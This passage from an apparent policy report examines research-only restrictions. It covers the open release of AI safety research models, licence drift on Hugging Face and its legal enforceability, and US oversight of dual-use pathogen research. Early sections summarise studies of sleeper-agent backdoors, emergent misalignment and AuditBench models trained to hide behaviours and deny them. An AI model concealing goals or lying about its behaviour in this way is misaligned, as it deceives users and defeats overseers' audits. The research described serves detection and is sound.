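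Haselhorst and colleagues used the open model from Price and colleagues to test a method for finding backdoors without knowing the trigger. They take a clean public model and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, where the backdoor is inactive. The imitation never learns the hidden behaviour. They then give both models a new prompt x and add up the differences between their internal states h over all layers l:

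s(x) = Σ ‖h_clean(x, l) − h_suspect(x, l)‖

A large s(x) suggests the suspect model is doing something unusual with that prompt. The team ranked 518 groups of prompts this way for the rebuilt sleeper agent. The ranking scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order, on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups come first. An auditor would still have to read a lot, but prompts containing the trigger stood out, at 11 standard deviations above ordinary ones.

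This test requires the suspect model's weights, so outsiders could not have run it on Anthropic's originals. That made the rebuilt model valuable to people working on defences. Its value to an attacker is less obvious. Researchers had been publishing on backdoors in neural networks since at least 2019, and a model that outputs statements of hatred is no use for sabotage. An attacker could learn from the paper's text that ordinary safety training may leave a backdoor in place, so withholding the weights did not conceal this.

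Anthropic kept its own trained models out of circulation, but others rebuilt the simple version of the method less than a year later. That rebuild doesn't establish how long it would take to reproduce the more elaborate sleeper agents.

### Emergent misalignment, with the data in the open

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. It suggested violence as a quick way to make money and advocated wiping out humanity. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment", because narrow training had produced broadly harmful behaviour that nobody had to design.

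GPT-4o's weights are private, but this did little to slow other groups' work on emergent misalignment, because the effect depended mainly on the training examples. OpenAI had reproduced it by June 2025. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported that training on incorrect answers in many fields could cause it, and identified a pattern of internal activity, a "toxic persona", that helps to control it. A little further training on harmless data could reverse the damage. Monitoring this pattern sometimes also showed that a training procedure was going wrong before tests of the model's answers did.

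By November 2026 Domingues and colleagues had collected 49 data files from this and related research. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 of the files, one at a time, and tested the resulting 104 models for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception. If r is the rate of a behaviour before training and r′ the rate afterwards, they measured the change as

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model misbehaves every time. A model whose rate of misbehavior rises from 50% to 75% scores 0.5, because that is half of the possible increase.

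The averages were 0.57 for Ministral 3 14B, 0.08 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, so having the data did not guarantee the effect. The training may not have reached enough of the Qwen model's unusual architecture. Ministral also became less capable, so some of its apparent misalignment may be due to that loss of capability. Deception increased more than any other behaviour with nine of the 13 files, although the models were already deceptive in roughly half or more of those tests before training.

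The original insecure code was one of the weaker files. Averaged over the eight models, it produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions researchers usually ask, though other tests still detected some changes. A competent group with the published data can still fail to reproduce the published result, at least with different models and settings, and a rebuild may need a lot of adjustment before it works.

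All of these rebuilds were done for research. Emergent misalignment would also be of little use to most criminals, who want a model that follows their instructions, not one that gives erratic advice. They have had a more direct option since at least 2023, when researchers showed that a little further training can make a model stop refusing harmful requests. The more plausible danger is that a company accidentally trains a model on bad data, and publication makes that mistake easier to recognise and fix. Keeping GPT-4o's weights private did not measurably affect how the finding spread.

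### AuditBench, which withheld almost nothing

Researchers need models with hidden behaviours to test methods for detecting them. In 2025 only a handful of such models were available, including a few that concealed a secret word. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56, built mainly on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours when asked.

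An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58%. Several tools that look inside the model helped with the easier cases but not the harder ones, and one intended to make the model more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

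The release included the models, their training data and the software for making more of them. Sheshadri and colleagues said it was for developing "alignment auditing as a quantitative, iterative science", but this statement doesn't forbid other uses. Other researchers soon used the release, and *Did you lie?*, a June 2026 study of lie detectors, recreated some of the behaviours in newer Qwen models. It reports that these models discuss the hidden behaviour in their private reasoning but deny it in their answers. One attempt failed because the model didn't lie consistently enough to be useful.

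The 56 models would be poorly suited to causing harm, because they play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 and the researchers put them in that role with written instructions before testing them. The software for making them is more adaptable, since someone could use it to give a model a different secret loyalty. That person would still have to persuade people to use the model, which is probably harder than training it.

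The documented reuse is by researchers testing detectors, which was the purpose of the release. Misuse would be harder to document, because researchers publish what they build and credit their sources, while a company selling a model with a secret loyalty would be unlikely to credit AuditBench.

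## Do licence restrictions survive reuse, and can anyone enforce them?

AuditBench came with a statement of purpose that doesn't prohibit any uses. Developers who want to prohibit some uses usually do so in a licence, hoping that the terms will reach everyone who gets a copy and that a court would enforce them. But the terms often get lost when people build on a model, and developers have a much weaker legal claim over weights than over code.

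### How often restrictive terms disappear

Licence drift is the loss or replacement of terms as people copy, modify and build on a model or dataset. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) measured it in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, using the public records of about 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models. They searched GitHub for Python code that named any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes". A name might appear only in an old comment, so they used software to check that each program loaded the model. This left about 7,000 models in roughly 140,000 projects. The results for software projects therefore describe popular models, not all 1.6 million.

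The team sorted licences by what they require and compared each model's licence with that of every project using it. Of the 362,424 model-project pairs, 128,568 (35.5%) conflicted under the team's rules. In at least 97% of the conflicts, the model had restrictive terms and the project had a permissive licence (which allows almost any use). Most conflicts involved licences written for machine learning, which often forbid specific uses, and about 12,600 involved non-commercial licences. Machine-learning licences reappeared in the project 0.4% of the time and non-commercial licences 6.7% of the time, compared with 91.9% for permissive licences.

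The 35.5% figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict, so it does not by itself show widespread disobedience. The rate is only 1.1% or 3.2% under two older sets of rules designed for ordinary software. Jewitt and colleagues consider those rules too lenient, because many machine-learning licences require any application that uses the model to include the original terms.

They have a point about the wording of the licences, but a project's licence normally covers the programmer's own code. If that code fetches a model from Hugging Face when someone runs it, the weights still come from the original page, under the original licence. The project has failed to mention the model's restrictions, but it hasn't removed them. The team also found that 81.5% of projects using commercial hosted models have permissive licences, and nobody would think those licences give users rights over the hosted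 models.

The evidence that people replace the terms on the weights themselves is better. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and linked those trained further to the models they came from. Licences tended to drift from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive or copyleft ones (copyleft requires modified versions to stay under the same terms). Someone who republishes modified weights under a permissive licence does claim to offer the weights on those terms. Model cards also became shorter and relied more on templates and automatic text, so a research-only warning on the original card could easily disappear without anyone meaning to delete it.

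### One chain from dataset to product

Licence terms can also get lost before there is a model. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced licences from datasets to the models trained on them, and then to applications. One example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into numbers so that software can compare their meanings. It is labelled Apache 2.0, and 1,656 applications on GitHub use it.

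Suppose a start-up uses this model to build a search tool that it sells to law firms. Its programmer sees the Apache label on the model's page and reasonably concludes that commercial use is allowed. But the page also lists 21 training datasets. Nine have no declared licence, so their creators haven't given anyone permission to use them. Another three have ShareAlike licences, which require anything derived from the data to keep the same terms. The law firms see only the start-up's own licence, which doesn't mention the datasets or their licences.

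Whether the start-up has broken any terms depends on whether a trained model counts as a derivative of its training data, which courts haven't settled. If they decide it does, a dataset's owner could object to the model and everything built on it, and the start-up would have had no warning from the label it checked.

Non-commercial terms disappear in the same way. The creators of the wukong100m dataset banned commercial use and derivatives, but none of the 89 models trained on it carry those restrictions. The ai-gradio project uses SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a model with a non-commercial licence, but declares no licence of its own. A company that adopted ai-gradio would have to look up the model to learn that its licence bans commercial use.

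These examples are typical of the 232,270 chains in the study. In 62.3% of them, at least one item had no declared licence. In the remaining chains, permissive terms survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while each restrictive type survived less than 7% of the time. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that developers who can't satisfy a restriction label their work permissive or leave out the licence. Some may do this, but many have probably never looked at the dataset's terms.

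The study may undercount research-only terms in particular. It grouped licences labelled "other" with missing ones, and a developer who writes a custom research licence might well choose "other" from the list.

### Missing texts and missing licences

Even permissive licences such as MIT, Apache and BSD have conditions, mainly that anyone who passes on a copy must include the licence text and the copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked whether this happens. They assembled 124,278 chains, each linking a dataset, a model and an application. In 28,724 of them, all three were labelled with one of these licences. Only 4.2% of the 4,077 models in that group included the full text of their stated licence, compared with 91.9% of the applications.

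The difference probably stems more from the platforms than from publishers' attitudes to the law. GitHub projects conventionally include a separate licence file. On Hugging Face, publishers usually declare a licence in the model card, and many provide nothing more. Large organisations do the same. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 of the best-known organisations on the site, only seven had both the licence text and a copyright notice.

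People can't preserve a notice that was never there, so the team also looked at the few models that had both. It found 2,104 links from these models to applications, and the notice survived in 121 of them (5.75%).

Losing an MIT notice does little harm in itself, since an author who chose that licence presumably wanted people to use the model. But if developers often drop a notice that the licence requires them to keep, they are unlikely to preserve a research-only warning that they have no duty to copy.

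Almost 70% of models on Hugging Face have no licence, and RedMonk warned that some of the licence labels on the rest are invalid. For example, some developers have put an Apache licence on a model trained using Llama, although they can't grant rights that Meta never gave them. Hemant Gupta explains in The Journal of Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & Law (2025) that a missing licence means the owner reserves all rights. Legally, an unlicensed model is therefore more restricted than a research-only one, though someone who finds a free download with no terms may well assume the opposite.

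None of these audits measured harmful use. The licence of StarCoder, a model that writes code, forbids uses such as surveillance. *Don't Trust the Label* found that 314 of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and had a recognised licence dropped those terms, but this doesn't show how the applications were used. An application that helps students correct their homework complies with a ban on surveillance even if its licence omits the ban, and one that includes the full licence could still be used to spy on people.

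The audits of full chains also cover a small part of the field. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data, and the developers who declare it may be more or less careful about licences than others. A search of public code misses private products, where a commercial breach might matter most.

### What copyright covers

A copyright owner can stop other people from copying a work, so someone who breaks a licence's conditions may be infringing copyright. This gives owners strong control over reuse because copyright applies to everyone, including people who got their copy from someone other than the owner.

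Courts have enforced licences on code. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a US appeals court treated the conditions of an open-source licence as enforceable under copyright. In 2024 a French appeal court awarded substantial damages against Orange for breaking the terms of a copyleft licence. A developer who put a research-only condition in the licence for an agent's code would therefore have a fairly solid claim against anyone who broke it.

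Copyright might not protect model weights. US copyright requires a human author, and Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that weights probably don't have one. A developer chooses the training data and method, but an automatic process sets the weights. The US Copyright Office takes a similar view of AI-generated pictures, comparing a prompt to the instructions a client gives an artist, which don't make the client the author. Copyright also doesn't protect procedures or methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

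Compiled software, like model weights, is a string of numbers that hardly anyone can read, yet copying it is still infringement. Henderson and Lemley distinguish the two because compiled software is a translation of code that a person wrote, while nobody wrote the weights in any form. This distinction is a good one for a model trained in the usual way, but it might be weaker if a developer had made many of the detailed choices by hand.

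A developer could try to claim copyright in something related to the weights, such as the selection of training data or the program that runs the model, but neither would help much. Developers collect most training data with automatic tools, which leaves little room for creative selection, and users can run the weights with someone else's program.

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found "no settled precedent" on copyright in model weights and, citing Henderson and Lemley, thought protection unlikely. GitHub complied with Meta's takedown notice over LLaMA without a court deciding the point, but anyone who refused to comply could have asked a judge whether there was a copyright to infringe. The same doubt affects unlicensed models, because "all rights reserved" means little if the developer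 has no rights in the weights.

### Why a contract may not follow the copy

A contract can restrict the use of material that copyright doesn't protect, but only if the user agreed to it. US courts generally enforce terms when a user has clicked "I agree", and they are sceptical of terms merely posted on a website. A gated download can secure the first kind of agreement. A README line such as "by using this tool, you agree" is closer to posted terms, especially if the user never opened the file.

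The larger problem is that a contract binds only the people who made it. Suppose Ana accepts a developer's research-only agreement, downloads the model weights and gives a copy to Ben, who builds a commercial product with them. If the agreement barred Ana from sharing the weights, the developer can sue her for breach. But the developer has no agreement with Ben, so to stop him it would normally need copyright in the weights, which it may not have.

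In practice, the developer may not know that Ana exists. It would have to prove which approved user leaked the file and how much money the leak had cost. If Ana is a student, she probably couldn't pay anyway. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing, so one careless user can put thousands of people in Ben's position.

Pre-emption is another obstacle in US law. Federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims, including contract claims, that would give a company something like copyright in material it doesn't own. In 2024 a federal court in California applied this reasoning against X, formerly Twitter, which had sued a company for collecting and selling public posts. X's users owned the posts, and the judge refused to let X use its terms of service to create a private copyright system. A developer that used a contract to stop people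 from copying its weights could face the same objection.

Courts disagree about how far pre-emption goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), another federal appeals court upheld a contract term against commercial use of a database, even though the data may not have been protected by copyright. Non-commercial AI licences are similar enough that a developer could cite this case with some hope of success. Other courts might reject the same claim, so the result could depend on where the developer sues.

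Henderson and Lemley think a term's enforceability also depends on its purpose. They consider bans on building competing models the least likely to be enforced, and narrow bans on harmful uses, such as impersonating a real person, more likely. A court can see a ban of the second kind as protecting someone's privacy or safety rather than controlling copies.

A research-only term probably falls somewhere between these. It excludes fraudsters, but also a dentist who wants to use the model for appointment reminders, and a judge has less reason to enforce a rule that mostly stops harmless business. Its limits are also vague. Gupta raises a similar problem with non-commercial licences, asking whether they allow a researcher to publish in a commercial journal or accept an industry grant. A court will struggle to decide who has broken a term if honest academics can't tell whether they are following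 it.

Laws against hacking are unlikely to help enforce licence restrictions. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't commit computer fraud merely by misusing information they were allowed to access. Henderson and Lemley conclude that someone who lawfully downloads weights and then removes their safety filter probably hasn't broken these laws, even if the licence forbids it.

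### The case for behavioural-use licences

Supporters of behavioural-use licences accept much of this but draw a different conclusion. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), two of whom helped propose these licences in 2020, see their growing use as evidence that developers want some control over what happens to their work. People used the team's online tool to create more than 300 such licences in 14 months, and chose the research-only version most often. Nearly half of the licences covered source code, where the legal basis is stronger.

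This shows that there is demand for restrictions, but not that they work. McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that tools for tracking adherence are "severely lacking", and fear that without such tools people will become cynical about the licences. They suggest hidden marks in a model's output, "fingerprints" that identify a model, and a public forum for reporting violations. These could help a developer discover that a company is using its model, but would be less helpful in showing that the use isn't research, since the model gives the same answers in a laboratory and a call centre. They also wouldn't give the developer copyright in the weights.

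Chae and colleagues blame developers for part of the problem. In January 2026 they examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy, which lists forbidden uses, while 61.4% had permissive open-source licences. Some developers use both, which creates the same contradiction as Harbour's README. For instance, Alibaba published a usage policy for its Qwen models but released most of them under Apache 2.0, and the model cards don't mention the policy.

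The permissive licence probably prevails in such a conflict. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without limiting their purpose, doesn't require users to accept any other agreement, and sets conditions for redistributing copies. That leaves no obvious place for a separate list of forbidden uses. Chae and colleagues therefore want standard use policies written into licences designed for weights. Developers could do this now, and it would at least stop them from granting rights in the licence that they try to withhold in a separate policy, though it wouldn't bind Ben if the weights have no copyright.

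Duan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire*, recognise that some people see no need to obey a licence that they never signed or that copyright may not support. But they worry that violations spread from one model to the next and become hard to repair, because nobody has a complete record of what depends on what. They propose a small set of licences written for models, with options such as non-commercial and responsible use. A company planning to sell its product for ten years may prefer clear terms to relying on a legal theory, not confirmed by any court, that it can ignore the licence.

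Even Henderson and Lemley think unenforceable terms can affect behaviour. Companies may comply to avoid an expensive lawsuit they would probably win, and experiments suggest that many people feel bound by contracts whether or not a court would enforce them. The Stanford and LMSYS researchers, for example, withheld their full weights to respect Meta's licence.

But licences mainly influence people who pose little danger. Meta's terms for Llama 3.2 forbid users to remove its safety measures and make no exception for research. Someone who wants to test how easily those measures fail has to risk a breach or ask for permission, while a criminal just removes them. A licence meant to reserve a model for research can therefore discourage some of the most useful research on it. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to forbid harmful uses directly. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026)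 is more favourable to behavioural-use licences, which it describes as a way to express what developers expect, but it considers them insufficient without wider oversight.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) nevertheless found that licences with acceptable-use policies were replacing open ones, measured by share of downloads. Some newer licences instead restrict companies by revenue. Willison (2026) reports in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”* that the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 under such a licence. A business that hosts models for others needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in 12 months. The French company Mistral went further with Devstral 2, denying any rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

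These limits are easier to enforce than a research-only term, because a large hosting company advertises the models it offers, publishes an address and has enough money to be worth suing. The limits protect the developer's income, but they don't restrict a small group of fraudsters, who are well below the threshold.

### Who has gone to court

By early 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of model developers suspending accounts but not of any going to court over their terms, even though users had broken them. For example, the licence for Stable Diffusion forbids using the model to harass or harm people, but many users have used it to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

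The cost of litigation is only part of the explanation, because some of these developers are among the richest companies in the world. Many of the developers also collect training data from websites whose terms forbid it. If a developer persuaded a court to enforce its own terms strictly, those websites could use the ruling against it. The developer might also lose, which would make it public that its licence was unenforceable.

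Owners of older kinds of work have had more success with copyright claims. Authors sued Anthropic over its use of pirated books, and the company settled for $1.5 billion, which a court approved in July 2026. The judge had ruled that training on the books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. The case shows that ignoring copyright can be expensive for an AI company. But nobody disputed that the books had human authors, so the case doesn't settle whether copyright protects model weights.

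Public authorities can act against misuse of a model without relying on its licence. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The suit relied on California's law against unfair business practices, so the city didn't have to show that anyone owned the weights or had agreed to any terms. It could also sue people who had received the models third-hand. But a city can act only against conduct that some law forbids, and commercial use of a research-only model, such as using it to sell cars, isn't illegal in itself.

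### The research exclusions in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act also applies whether or not the developer owns its weights. As adopted in 2024, the Act has two exclusions for research in Article 2. The first covers systems and models put into service solely for scientific research, along with their output. The second covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

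Both of the Act's exclusions depend on what people do with a system, so a research-only line in a README can't secure either one. If the Harbour group tests its haggling agent against a simulated buyer, the second exclusion applies. If it lets the agent email real car buyers, that exclusion no longer applies, because the group is testing in real-world conditions. The dealer who later uses Harbour to haggle with customers can't rely on the first exclusion, because selling cars isn't scientific research. The Act's rules for that kind of system would then apply to the dealer's use.

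It is harder to tell whether publishing a system puts it on the market. That happens when someone supplies the system in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. A company that gives away a model to attract customers could meet that test even if it calls the release research. A university that posts code beside a paper has a better argument that its activity isn't commercial, but the argument weakens if a business partner paid for the work and plans to sell it.

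## How does oversight of dual-use life-science research compare?

The EU's research exclusions depend on what people do with an AI system, whatever its developer calls it. Biologists have worked for much longer under similar rules for dual-use research, which is research with a good purpose whose results could also cause serious harm. For example, a study of how a virus becomes more contagious might help a health agency prepare for an epidemic, but it might also help someone start one.

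In the United States, the main safeguard for dual-use life-science research is a review before the government funds an experiment, whereas a research-only disclaimer usually appears when the work is finished. Reviewers also put conditions on the scientist who does the work, while a disclaimer is meant to restrain whoever receives the results.

### The Fink report and its advisory board

Modern US oversight grew out of *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 National Research Council study commonly called the Fink report after Gerald Fink, the geneticist who chaired the committee. The committee named seven kinds of experiment that scientists should discuss before carrying out or publishing them. These included making a vaccine ineffective, making a disease more contagious, helping a germ infect new species, and making a germ harder to detect.

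The committee wanted scientists to govern themselves, with local biosafety committees examining proposals and journals examining manuscripts. It also recommended a national board to advise them, and the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity that year. The board could advise a journal to withhold material but couldn't require it to. In 2005 the board considered a paper on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus and supported publication.

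### The bird flu papers of 2011

The board faced a harder decision in autumn 2011. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. H5N1 had infected few people, but more than half of the confirmed patients had died. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both groups, and no US policy at the time required a dual-use review before such work began. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

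In December the board recommended that the journals publish the main findings but leave out the details that would let a reader repeat the work. The board had never asked for that before. The journals agreed to wait, but they wanted the government to find a way to get the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments to allow time for discussion. The pause lasted until January 2013, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

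The plan to redact the papers ran into trouble over who would receive the missing parts. Countries with outbreaks in poultry had a strong claim to them, since they would be the first to see a dangerous virus emerge. But somebody would have had to vet hundreds of people in many countries and stop them from passing the details on. Since 1985, US policy had left basic research unrestricted unless the government classified it, and freedom-of-information and export laws made it awkward to share a paper with only some people. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together a small group, mostly flu specialists, who concluded that no workable scheme could be ready soon and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

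The board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts. Fouchier had made it clearer that his ferrets did not die when they caught the virus through the air. Early press reports had led many people to assume that they did. Members also received a classified briefing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to do the same for Fouchier's. The majority thought that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and that the findings could help countries watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained in a letter to NIH that the organisers had arranged the meeting to produce this result.

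The board changed its mind because the danger looked smaller than it had in December and because nobody had found a practical way to share the details selectively. It's hard to tell which reason counted for more, but the second would have applied even if the virus had been as deadly as people first feared.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. Fouchier faced another obstacle because the Dutch government regarded sending his manuscript to a US journal as an export. European rules require a licence to export certain dual-use goods, including technical information about some pathogens, but exempt basic scientific research. Fouchier thought the exemption covered him and at first threatened to send the paper without a licence. He then applied under protest and received the licence in late April, and *Science* published the paper in June.

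Erasmus went to court over the principle. In 2013 a Dutch district court ruled for the government, finding that the work had a practical aim and so fell outside the exemption. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether a scientist needs a licence to publish, because Erasmus already had its licence and no longer had anything to gain from the case.

The export rule gave officials the legal power over publication that the advisory board lacked, and it applied regardless of who had paid for the research. It delayed Fouchier's paper by a few weeks. The board's request delayed both papers for longer because two journals with reputations to protect chose to cooperate. A group that wanted to ignore the board could have posted its manuscript online.

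As far as is publicly known, no one has used either paper to cause harm in the 14 years since. That isn't strong evidence that publication was safe, because few people have the laboratory, the skill and the desire to start a pandemic. The benefits are also disputed. Public-health laboratories look for the published changes when they assess new strains of bird flu, but a change that matters in one strain may matter much less in another.

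### How review moved to the start of a project

The government responded to the dispute by examining research earlier. On 29 March 2012, it issued a policy that told federal agencies to check the projects they funded for work with 15 dangerous germs and toxins. An experiment with one of these needed closer scrutiny if it was likely to have any of seven worrying results, such as making a germ resistant to treatment. A 2014 policy extended the duty to universities and other research institutions, which had to set up their own review committees.

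Later in 2014 the government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in people. It lifted that pause in December 2017, when it introduced a framework for research likely to create enhanced pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Proposals for such research needed a second review by the Department of Health and Human Services. Only a few received one, which critics took as a sign that NIH was referring too few proposals for it.

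### Horsepox, which no review stopped

In January 2018 a group led by David Evans at the University of Alberta reported in *PLOS ONE* that it had made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is not a serious threat to people, and scientists believe it has died out in nature. But it is closely related to smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, were supposed to hold smallpox virus, and officials had relied on that. The paper made it much harder to believe that guarding those two stocks was enough.

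The US rules didn't apply because horsepox was not among the 15 listed agents, the work took place in Canada, and the funding came from Tonix, a private company that hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Evans's group had approached the relevant authorities, but a WHO committee later suggested that those authorities may not have fully appreciated what they were approving. After two other journals turned the paper down, *PLOS ONE* sent it to a committee on dual-use research, which decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

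Evans argued that scientists had already made other viruses from synthetic DNA, so the result was predictable, and that governments needed to face it. Critics, including the biosecurity researcher Gregory Koblentz, replied that the vaccine was a weak justification because safer smallpox vaccines already existed. Both could be right, since an expert may have known that the work was possible, but a published demonstration could still have saved a less capable group from trying approaches that don't work. Nobody is known to have used the paper to recreate smallpox.

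### The 2024 policy, step by step

In May 2024 the United States Government (2024) replaced the earlier policies with a single policy that divided risky research into two categories. Research fell into Category 1 if it involved a germ or toxin on a much longer list than before, if experts could reasonably expect it to produce one of nine outcomes, and if somebody could use the results to cause serious harm with little or no modification. Category 2 covered work likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous or to bring back an extinct one.

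Suppose a virologist wanted to study how a listed virus becomes resistant to a drug. She would first decide whether her project might fall into either category, and tell the funding agency when she applied. The agency would judge the science. If it was interested, a committee at her university would settle on a category, weigh the risks against the benefits and draft a plan to reduce the risks. The agency would then have to approve the plan before she could start the experiments.

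A Category 2 project also went to a panel at the agency's parent department. The panel had to include experts in biology, security, law enforcement, ethics and public health. It had to be satisfied that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. A senior official, normally at assistant secretary level or above, made the final decision. Agencies were supposed to finish within 90 days if possible.

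Reviewers could require changes to the experiments, tighter laboratory security or a plan for communicating the results. If Maria got an unexpected result that put her research into either category, she had to stop work and report it. She could lose her grant if she didn't follow the rules, and her university could lose funding for other life-science research, so her colleagues had a reason to care whether she filled in the form honestly.

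These rules went further than the old ones, but Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that they were narrower than a proposal from the year before. They would still not have covered the horsepox project, because a private company had paid for it in another country.

### The 2025 order and the rules in force now

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order telling officials to replace it. The White House order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), called for ending federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, such as China, and suspending it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. The order targeted work that makes a germ or toxin more harmful and could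 have serious consequences for society. NIH stopped accepting new applications for such work after 7 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

The order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, and they took more than a year. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH and supported tighter limits, called the delay "very disappointing" in an interview with Reason (2025). Meanwhile, members of Congress had introduced bills to ban some of this funding or give decisions to an independent board, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office.

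The replacement came on 20 July 2026. It drops the list of germs and applies to any biological agent that can cause harm (United States Government, 2026). It prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes resemble the Fink committee's seven experiments, though the committee wanted scientists to discuss such work before doing it.

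The ban also covers reconstructing extinct agents, so it could apply to a federally funded horsepox project. It includes mirror organisms too, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules living things normally use.

A single independent body reviews proposals from across the government that might lead to one of the seven outcomes but don't yet meet the definition of banned research. It checks that the researchers have changed the experiments enough to avoid a banned result. Researchers must certify in writing whether their work falls under the rules, and the body may audit up to 25% of the certificates for work declared outside them. If a funded project unexpectedly becomes banned research, the scientist must stop at once and tell the funder within 24 hours.

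Penalties include the immediate loss of current federal funding and up to five years without new federal money for life-science research. Compliance also counts as "material" to the government's decision to pay, so a false certificate could lead to a fraud claim.

This policy is in force as of December 2026, and ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's official summary, confirms that it replaces the 2024 policy. But the system for carrying it out is unfinished. The review body was due by 18 October and detailed guidance from funding agencies by 17 November, while universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced that work NIH had already flagged would stay paused until the agency set its own requirements. Harvard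 Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still described the work as paused in late November. For NIH researchers, the 2025 suspension therefore still matters more in practice than the new review.

### Too narrow for some, too broad for others

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, gave the 2024 policy an A minus when he spoke to Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the *New York Times*. He found it clearer than the old guidance but objected that the public would learn too little about the risky projects officials approved. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University who usually worries more about rules that obstruct useful research, also responded fairly warmly.

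Lipsitch and Gronvall were both less happy in 2026. Lipsitch thought officials could apply the new policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gronvall believed it was meant to discourage all infectious-disease research. They started from opposite concerns and both found the policy unclear, so its wording is probably at fault.

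The ASM (2026), the main professional society for American microbiologists, supports oversight but warns that the broad definitions would hamper the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk banning useful work. The earlier suspension gives this worry some support. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article republished by the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects have been paused since 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

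The penalties could make scientists cautious even about work that the policy permits. A researcher who fails to recognise an unexpected result as dangerous could lose funding for five years, so choosing another subject may be safest. The policy offers some protection, since its definition of research with "potential" for a banned outcome excludes results that experts consider possible but highly unlikely. Still, a young scientist without a permanent job may not want to risk a career on how a reviewer interprets "non-trivial likelihood".

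The opposite complaint is that the rules miss too much, especially research without federal money. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* (2025), NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, found the order promising in parts but thought it left gaps and threatened research that protects people. The White House had asked for a strategy on privately funded work within 180 days. The 2026 policy still leaves this to a working group and acknowledges that stopping all such research would require new legislation.

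### Reviewing AI systems before anyone builds them

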